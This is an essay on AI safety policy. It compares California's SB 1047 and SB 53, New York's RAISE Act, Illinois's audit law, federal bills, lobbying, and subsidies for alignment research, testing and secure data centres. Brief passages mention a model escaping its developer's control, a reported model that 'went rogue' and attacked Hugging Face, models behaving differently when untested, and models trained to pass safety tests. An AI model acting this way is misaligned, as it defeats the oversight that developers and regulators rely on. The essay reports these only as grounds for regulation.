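Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills, and both refer to catastrophic harm. An early version of SB 1047 covered mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*. SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, including incidents in which a model escapes its developer's control.

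The duties were very different. This comparison draws on CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025):

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training, with the ability to shut the model down | Required and published, but the company chooses its own standards |
| Release | Banned if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed once the company publishes a report on the model |
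| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| New regulator | A Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Cloud-computing firms | Must check customers who could train a frontier model | No duty |

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train a model. Its safety plan includes tests of the model's hacking ability, but managers skip them, and a criminal then uses the model to shut down a power grid. Under SB 1047, the state could have sought a fine of up to $20 million for a first offence, as well as damages. Under SB 53, it can seek at most $1 million for the company's failure to follow its plan. If the plan had never promised those tests, the company might not have broken SB 53.

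SB 1047 provoked an "intense lobbying campaign" (Brice, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024). Employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, but OpenAI, the US Chamber of Commerce and Nancy Pelosi opposed it (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024).

Some opponents of SB 1047 objected to its focus on catastrophe as well as its requirements. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), industry groups called the catastrophes the bill aimed to prevent "theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real". House Science Committee Democrats complained that the bill concentrated on speculative misuse instead of scams and nonconsensual pornography.

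But the same Democrats supported the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for public computing. Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote long letters attacking other provisions but said little about whistleblowers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Wiener kept both the whistleblower protections and the computing plan in SB 53.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom accepted the argument from catastrophe, agreeing with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to harmless uses.

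SB 53's lighter duties explain why Newsom signed it, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, better than his complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. SB 53 has the same computing threshold, 10²⁶ calculations in training, and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Those duties also changed some companies' positions. Anthropic supported SB 53 because the bill would formalise what Anthropic and other leading developers already did, and contrasted it with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". Wiener similarly said that the bill turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law, according to the California State Senate.

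This raises the same doubt as a subsidy for people who would have bought an electric car anyway. If companies were going to publish safety plans regardless, the law has achieved little by requiring them. Anthropic answered that competition would give companies more and more reason to cut back on safety and disclosure. How much SB 53 achieves depends on whether that is true.

Legislators narrowed the lighter bill late in the process. They removed audits planned for 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Several trade groups still opposed the bill or wanted more amendments. Three of them, including the California Chamber of Commerce, used catastrophic risk as an argument against it, complaining that it failed to address "the very real risks" from small developers. Other industry groups had dismissed catastrophe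 as theoretical a year earlier.

The presentation of the law changed too. The press release *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) praises the state's technology companies at length. Neither it nor Newsom's *SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) contains the word "catastrophe" or "catastrophic", although the law is about catastrophic risk.

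Talking about innovation may have made the 2025 law easier to sign, but it wasn't enough in 2024, when SB 1047's full title began "Safe and Secure Innovation" and the bill also included public computing. By 2025, Newsom also had a report from his own expert panel recommending transparency rules, and Congress still hadn't passed a national law. Comparing the two bills therefore doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the policy instrument, but it does show that a governor could sign a bill that named catastrophe.

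### New York weakened its bill and Illinois went further

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in a similar way, within a single bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage (Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*).

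Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act only if legislators amended it. Negotiators removed the deployment ban, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) attributes the weaker terms to aggressive pressure from technology companies and others.

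The companies didn't get everything they wanted. In New York, developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The new state office can also add rules, including more reporting requirements (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

The sponsors warned about biological weapons and automated crime throughout, even as the ban and the large fines disappeared, so the governor and the companies were evidently bargaining over the duties.

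Illinois then restored the audit requirement that California had given up. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires the largest developers to hire independent auditors every year. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said the aim was to act "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Pritzker instead emphasized "responsible innovation and growth" (JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026).

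The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported this bill, as did Anthropic. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, argued that the harms were no longer theoretical. He said that someone had already used AI to attack a water utility. (Engagious' discussion groups had also found a catastrophe more believable after they heard about a real incident.)

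Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that auditors will check only whether a company followed its own safety plan. A company could follow a poor plan and still release a dangerous model.

### Laws about children and deepfakes

Legislatures have passed laws on more familiar harms much faster. In the 30 days around his veto of SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the bills he signed mainly concerned deepfakes and people's digital likenesses. California took another year to pass a law on frontier AI. In 2025, the US House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2. The act requires websites to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, published without the subject's consent.

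Bills on popular subjects can still stall or divide the parties. The NO FAKES Act, which would make people liable for unauthorised digital copies of someone's voice or appearance, had not moved beyond introduction as of August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). In December 2025, a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harm to children. Many of the narrow bills had support from both parties, but the broader ones divided them (Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

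California provides the most useful comparison because Newsom received two bills about children and chatbots in autumn 2025. SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI if they might think otherwise, to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours to take a break. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on the same day. In his veto message, he said he shared AB 1064's goal but feared it could amount to a ban on children using these products.

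| | Could keep a product off the market | Mainly disclosure and safety procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Argued from catastrophe | SB 1047: vetoed | SB 53: signed |
| Argued from child safety | AB 1064: vetoed | SB 243: signed |

Newsom signed both of the lighter bills and vetoed both of the stricter ones, whichever danger their supporters emphasised. Four decisions by one governor, in a state with a large AI industry, can't establish a general rule. But unlike the American climate laws, they cover all four combinations in the table, and they suggest that emphasising a different danger would not have prevented the veto of SB 1047.

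The child-safety argument may have given SB 243 stronger enforcement than SB 53. People harmed by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53.

### Bills in Congress and attempts to override the states

Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It could have displaced the California, New York and Illinois laws (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft (the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)).

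Seven weeks later the two introduced its frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act. The bill included independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophe and keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

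Later proposals go well beyond the state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

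If one of these bills passed with those powers intact, it would be the first good evidence that Congress will accept strict rules for frontier AI. A long list of proposals is much weaker evidence, because members can introduce bills without persuading anyone else to vote for them.

Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from the same tax and spending bill that cut the clean-energy credits. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove it, argued that states needed to be able to protect children and artists. So arguments about familiar harms helped preserve the states' power to pass laws on frontier AI.

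President Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that threatened to sue states and withhold federal broadband money, as Government Technology reported. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

### Lobbying and election money

Large technology companies spent millions of dollars on a late campaign against SB 53, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. The RAISE Act's sponsors said that lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to defeat or weaken their bill, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

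Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes what it considers excessive AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, over three times what opponents spent against Washington State's carbon fee in 2018. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

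Governors signed all three state frontier laws after Leading the Future launched, so the threat of its spending did not prevent them. The threat may have made politicians more willing to weaken the laws, though the companies' ordinary lobbying could also explain that.

OpenAI supported the Illinois law while its president was funding a campaign against politicians like Bores. Similarly, some companies negotiated the 2009 cap-and-trade bill while belonging to trade associations that fought it. A company's support for one bill is therefore weak evidence of what its leaders will do about the next.

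### Have warnings of catastrophe worked?

Campaigners who lead with catastrophe can cite laws in three states, one of which passed the Illinois House unanimously. California's legislature had also passed SB 1047 despite heavy lobbying. These results are better than the message tests would suggest, perhaps because legislators have time to hear evidence and companies' own experts have publicly warned about the risk.

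Critics can reply that the laws require companies to describe their safety work but not to do it well. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the main duties. So far, laws passed on the argument from catastrophe have produced information about frontier AI but created little power to act on it.

Both accounts fit the record, but later laws have been less weak. New York shortened the reporting deadline, and Illinois added the audits that California had dropped. Disclosure may also help produce stricter laws if companies' reports reveal problems legislators didn't know about. That would be a kind of policy feedback, but it is too early to tell whether it is happening.

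### What laws about familiar harms can miss

Strict rules have passed more easily for data centres. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local measures on the November 2026 ballot, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Local voters risked little by rejecting data centres, unlike a governor who worries about driving away an industry.

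These votes may slow AI development a little by making computing power scarcer or more expensive. But a company blocked in one town can build in another, and construction limits don't require it to test the models it trains.

Child-safety rules don't cover a model that no child uses. Suppose a company trains a model to do AI research and lets only its own staff use it. SB 243 wouldn't apply, however dangerous the model is. A deepfake law would apply only if someone used the model to make an illegal image or recording. SB 53, however, requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from such internal use.

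Campaigns about familiar harms can still help pass frontier AI laws. SB 53's registered supporters included Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and California's labour federation, alongside groups that work on extinction risk. Unlike AI researchers, members of parents' groups and unions live in every legislator's district.

The danger is that the federal government could satisfy these allies and still override frontier safety laws. Trump's December 2025 order called for a federal law to override state AI rules, except those on child safety and most of those on data-centre infrastructure. It made no such exception for frontier safety laws. If Congress followed that plan, parents and towns could keep the rules they had won while California, New York and Illinois lost their laws on catastrophic risk.

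## What would an AI counterpart of clean-energy industrial policy pay for?

Governments can also pay for AI safety instead of requiring it. Companies have little reason to lobby against a grant, so spending might avoid the kind of fight that weakened the state laws on frontier AI. But to work like a clean-energy subsidy, the spending would also have to make a safer substitute cheaper and create companies that profit from the change. A solar subsidy, for example, leads a power company to build a solar farm and burn less coal.

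Solar panels produce the same electricity as coal plants, but nobody sells a safer substitute with all the abilities of a frontier model. The British government came closest to trying to build one through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, its agency for high-risk research. Under the original plan, "gatekeeper" software would have let an AI system control something like an energy network only with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped success would help persuade governments to allow powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

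ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tools for proving that software and other systems work correctly. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that AI had advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA is now funding safer substitutes for the software that AI might attack, rather than a safer substitute for frontier AI.

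### Alignment research and independent testing

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. A company that funds it pays the whole cost up front, but its rivals can use many of the results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies this as the standard reason for public research grants.

The largest such effort by the UK government is the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, which awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. Researchers received £50,000 to £1 million each, and some could also get free computing power. The money came from governments, charities and AI companies, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Applications have closed, and the institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. Britain's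 Sovereign AI programme, which invests in domestic AI companies, has £500 million (International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026)).

Governments can also build up an industry that tests AI for buyers and regulators. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts 524 companies in this market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It forecasts more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to using AI. These figures cover assurance for all kinds of AI, so they are a poor guide to how many companies could test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

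Public spending on testing is much smaller. Britain has an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, according to OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). A central part of it is a measurement centre at the National Physical Laboratory, backed by £10.5 million from the government, according to Horton's *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). FedScoop reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years.

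Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, offered an amendment to raise CAISI's budget to $100 million. At a hearing, he argued for the centre's work by citing OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. He was using loss of control, rather than jobs or growth, to argue for public money.

### Safer software, biological defences and secure data centres

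Some unsafe software has a safer substitute. Programs written in older languages such as C can read or change parts of a computer's memory that they shouldn't, and attackers exploit these mistakes. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them by checking the code before it runs. *The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a $100 million non-profit that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used code into Rust before 2030. Engineers would check that each new version did the same job as the old one, and federal agencies would favour the safer software when buying. Technology companies would contribute 30% to 40% of the money.

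IFP estimates that this would save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities at an average cost of $4.8 million, and that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix. The expected cost is then $27,000 per vulnerability, so the estimate implies that the project would remove about 74,000 of them. IFP acknowledges that many organisations are slow to install new software, which could reduce the savings, but even a twentieth of them would cover the project's cost.

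Companies may now do much of this work. IBM and Red Hat have launched a project to protect open-source code with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers, according to *Can Chainguard Save Open Source Software From Mythos?*. The funding is 50 times IFP's proposed budget, so a public programme would do the most good by concentrating on code that companies neglect. ARIA is going further than translation by paying teams to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team then tries to break.

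Biological defences are slower to deploy than software fixes. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* argues that AI can help defenders find and fix software flaws about as quickly as it helps attackers exploit them. But vaccines, or lamps that kill airborne germs, could take longer to reach people than a fast-moving virus. IFP wants governments to speed up these defences and make sure that companies selling made-to-order DNA screen their orders and customers. It supports these restrictions even though it generally prefers building defences to central control of AI.

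The most expensive proposal is for data centres that could resist the most capable foreign spies. IFP recommends starting with small pilots that run finished models but don't train new ones from scratch. The full-scale sites that follow would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and private partners would help run them. IFP doubts that companies will build such sites themselves, because other people would bear most of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model. A company that spent heavily on security could also fall behind its rivals.

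Two other kinds of spending, public computing and support for workers who lose their jobs to AI, are less closely tied to safety. California's SB 53 includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and *Expert Survey* (2025) suggests using a federal pilot for shared AI resources to make neglected safety research cheaper. But researchers can use the same computers to make AI more capable, so the benefit depends on who gets access. Support for workers wouldn't make a model safer, but it could bring unions into a coalition for a wider bill.

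### Paying for effort or for results

A grant pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed, which suits basic research. A tax credit lets companies choose their own projects and claim back part of the cost. With a purchase commitment, the government pays only if somebody delivers what it agreed to buy.

ZEW, a German economic research institute, has proposed that the EU promise fixed sums for reaching safety milestones, as governments have promised to buy vaccines not yet developed. A vaccine trial can show fairly clearly whether a vaccine works, but a company could train a model to pass the EU's test without making it much safer. ZEW therefore wants independent teams to try to break the winning models.

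Governments can also use their ordinary purchasing power, but Britain has so far used it largely to promote AI. Through its Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme, it is seeking systems that automate work in health services and make AI computing more efficient, according to ITPro's *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services*.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) is a good example of a subsidy with conditions. The group, which campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote it for the budget reconciliation bill that Congress was then preparing. A tax credit fits the Senate's rules for such bills, whereas a duty to test models probably would not. Developers could claim 25% of their spending on safety and security research if they met three conditions:

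- They spend more on this research than in the previous year.
- They publish the results, leaving out anything too sensitive.
- They keep a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities.

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel applies the credit to an imaginary company, Matrix, which has a pre-tax income of $1 billion and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel describes a quarter of that spending, $10 million, both as a tax credit and as income exempt from tax. A credit would cut the company's tax bill by $10 million, while exempting $10 million of income would save it only $2.1 million at the 21% federal corporate rate.

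Even a full credit could be a bad bargain, depending on what Matrix spent the year before:

| Spending last year | Extra research this year | Public cost per extra dollar, credit on all spending | Public cost per extra dollar, credit on the increase only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $20 million | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| $35 million | $5 million | $2.00 | $0.25 |
| $39 million | $1 million | $10.00 | $0.25 |

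Haykel's example applies the credit to all $40 million. Congress could avoid the worst cases by subsidising only the increase in spending. The table also assumes that Matrix would not have raised its spending without the credit, although a fast-growing AI company probably would have.

The other conditions vary in value. Publication lets the whole field use research that taxpayers helped to fund. The public plan adds less than it did in 2025, because of the new state laws on frontier AI. The list of qualifying research is broad and includes "human-AI collaboration", which can be hard to distinguish from ordinary product design.

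### Can a safety subsidy make AI more dangerous?

A solar panel displaces coal power, but making an AI system safer may just make it easier to sell. If research halves the chance of a serious failure each time a company uses an AI agent, and companies respond by using agents three times as much, the expected number of failures rises by half.

Governments often promote safety research on these grounds. When the UK government announced the Alignment Project, it promised that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and keep Britain competitive. That is a good argument for persuading a finance ministry, but a government that makes it also concedes that the research is meant to complement frontier AI, not replace it.

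How much a safety subsidy would increase AI sales depends on the kind of safety. Customers already pay to avoid some failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about cancellations. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models everyday failures like this. Competing businesses that use AI have good reason to invest in preventing them, but the company that supplies the model may invest too little because it doesn't receive all the benefit. Subsidies for this work would probably increase sales. Subsidies for research into dangers that customers don't notice, such as whether a model behaves differently when it isn't being tested, should increase sales less.

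Most existing industrial policy for AI makes no such distinction. The United States has subsidised chip factories, and the EU plans large computing centres that it calls AI gigafactories. Both increase the supply of computing power, which can improve or worsen safety.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show why. In their model, companies divide computing power between performance and safety, and better performance can make a system harder to keep safe. If a company doubles its computing power and divides it in the same proportions, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by

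2^(α − θβ),

where α measures how much extra computing improves safety, β how much it improves performance, and θ how much better performance undermines safety. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that the company starts with a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If θ is 0.5, doubling its computing power lowers the chance to about 8.5%. If θ is 1.5, the chance rises to about 11.7%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of θ for future AI systems, so it would be risky to assume that cheap computing helps.

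Subsidising a responsible company is also risky. In the same model, supporting a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its competitors often makes a disaster more likely, partly because a closer race encourages everyone to take less care. A large enough subsidy to one company can make a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without falling behind. But a government would have to be very confident in that company to give it such a lead.

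*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of later work by the same team, finds that subsidies companies can spend only on safety do better than general subsidies for computing. Subsidies for reaching a certified level of safety, and penalties for falling short of it, can do much better still.

A company can accept $10 million for safety research and move $10 million of its own money to making models more capable, which is a likely weakness of subsidies for safety spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". Certification deals with this problem because the inspector judges how safe the company will be after it has responded to the subsidy. But the inspector needs a reliable way to measure the safety of a frontier model, which is a reason to fund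 testing methods first.

### Do conditions and defensive technology answer the objection?

The candidates differ in what they would displace and who would want to keep them:

| Spending | What it could displace | How it could speed up AI | Likely defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Less safe ways of training models | Makes models more useful and easier to sell | Academics, AI companies |
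| Independent testing | Untested releases, if customers or laws demand tests | Reassures buyers | Assurance companies |
| Safer software | Vulnerable code | Little direct effect | Security companies, software users |
| Biological defences | Slower responses to outbreaks | Little direct effect | Makers of vaccines and equipment |
| Secure data centres | Sites that foreign spies could enter | Makes AI easier to use for defence | Builders, chip makers, AI companies |
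| Public computing | Nothing in particular | Lets more people develop AI | Universities |

Spending on defensive technology is the best answer to the objection. Safer software helps protect a hospital whichever model an attacker uses, including one from a developer that no American law can reach. Attackers can still turn to other methods, such as tricking employees, and a government might become more willing to allow the release of models that are good at hacking. But this spending replaces something dangerous, as spending on solar power does.

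Secure data centres are a harder case. They would make it harder for criminals or foreign governments to steal a dangerous model, and IFP points out that developing the security tools would not in itself slow AI down. That makes the proposal easier to support, but a company could still train a dangerous model as quickly as before.

Conditions work only if companies want the money enough to accept them. Matrix earns $10 million in less than four days. It would be better off refusing the credit than accepting a condition that cost it a week's profit, so a credit of this size can buy published research but not a serious delay to a release. The government would have more leverage if it offered something companies can't easily get elsewhere. For example, it could reserve its secure data centres for models that had passed independent tests.

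### Who would lobby to keep the money?

Clean-energy credits showed that policy feedback needs beneficiaries who are organised and willing to defend the policy. The Alignment Project's grants went to researchers in eight countries, who have little influence over any one government's budget.

American supporters of AI testing are better organised, with mixed results. Americans for Responsible Innovation led a letter from two dozen advocacy groups, academic institutions and AI companies supporting more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. NIST's budget rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion. But only $55 million of that was for AI research and measurement, including CAISI's unchanged $10 million, according to a letter to House appropriators published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

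Assurance companies could become more like the solar industry. In Britain, the trade body techUK leads an industry advisory group that brings together builders of assurance tools and companies that buy AI (techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*). Assurance companies would gain from a law that required audits, so funding their growth could help stricter rules pass later. They would have less reason to support a law that kept models off the market, since they earn money when companies release AI and pay for checks.

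Secure data centres may have the strongest potential lobby. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. These companies would have much more at stake in a programme worth tens of billions of dollars than academics have in a £1 million grant. But they might keep their own subsidy without doing much for the rest of the agenda, like the biofuel and carbon-capture companies whose credits survived in 2025.

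Broad approval is easier to find than organised support. IFP's *The Launch Sequence*, the collection containing its software and data-centre proposals, includes statements from a Democratic senator, the head of the conservative group American Compass, and executives at Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Most of these supporters praise AI for science and national security in general terms, which commits them to very little when Congress has to choose between budgets.

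### Developers who turn the money down

AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recommends tax credits and purchasing incentives to make progress while new mandates are hard to pass. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel similarly argue that the tax code can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, which should appeal to politicians who fear losing a race with China. But while cheaper solar power takes customers from coal companies, a safety subsidy that leaves capability research just as profitable gives companies no reason to do less of it.

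Voluntary subsidies also miss the most reckless developers, who matter most if a single company can cause a disaster. Suppose that four companies each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a fifth company has a 20% chance. If the risks are independent, the total chance is about 23%. Subsidies that cut the first four companies' risks to 0.1% each would lower the total only to about 20%. A rule that instead cut the fifth company's risk to 1% would lower the total to about 5%.

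Such rules could require every developer to pass tests before releasing a model, as Third Way's *Check Before Launch* recommends. They would also have to cover dangerous models that a company uses only internally. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a policy between a subsidy and a penalty, in which the government takes back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spends the money on public safety. This could affect companies that ignore a safety credit, as long as they claim other tax benefits.

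A regulator could also decide how companies use their computing power. In Gan's model, moving some of it from serving customers to safety research, with more moved early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. These results depend on being able to tell safety research from capability research. Customers would get poorer service, so a developer would risk losing them to competitors unless the rule applied to everyone.
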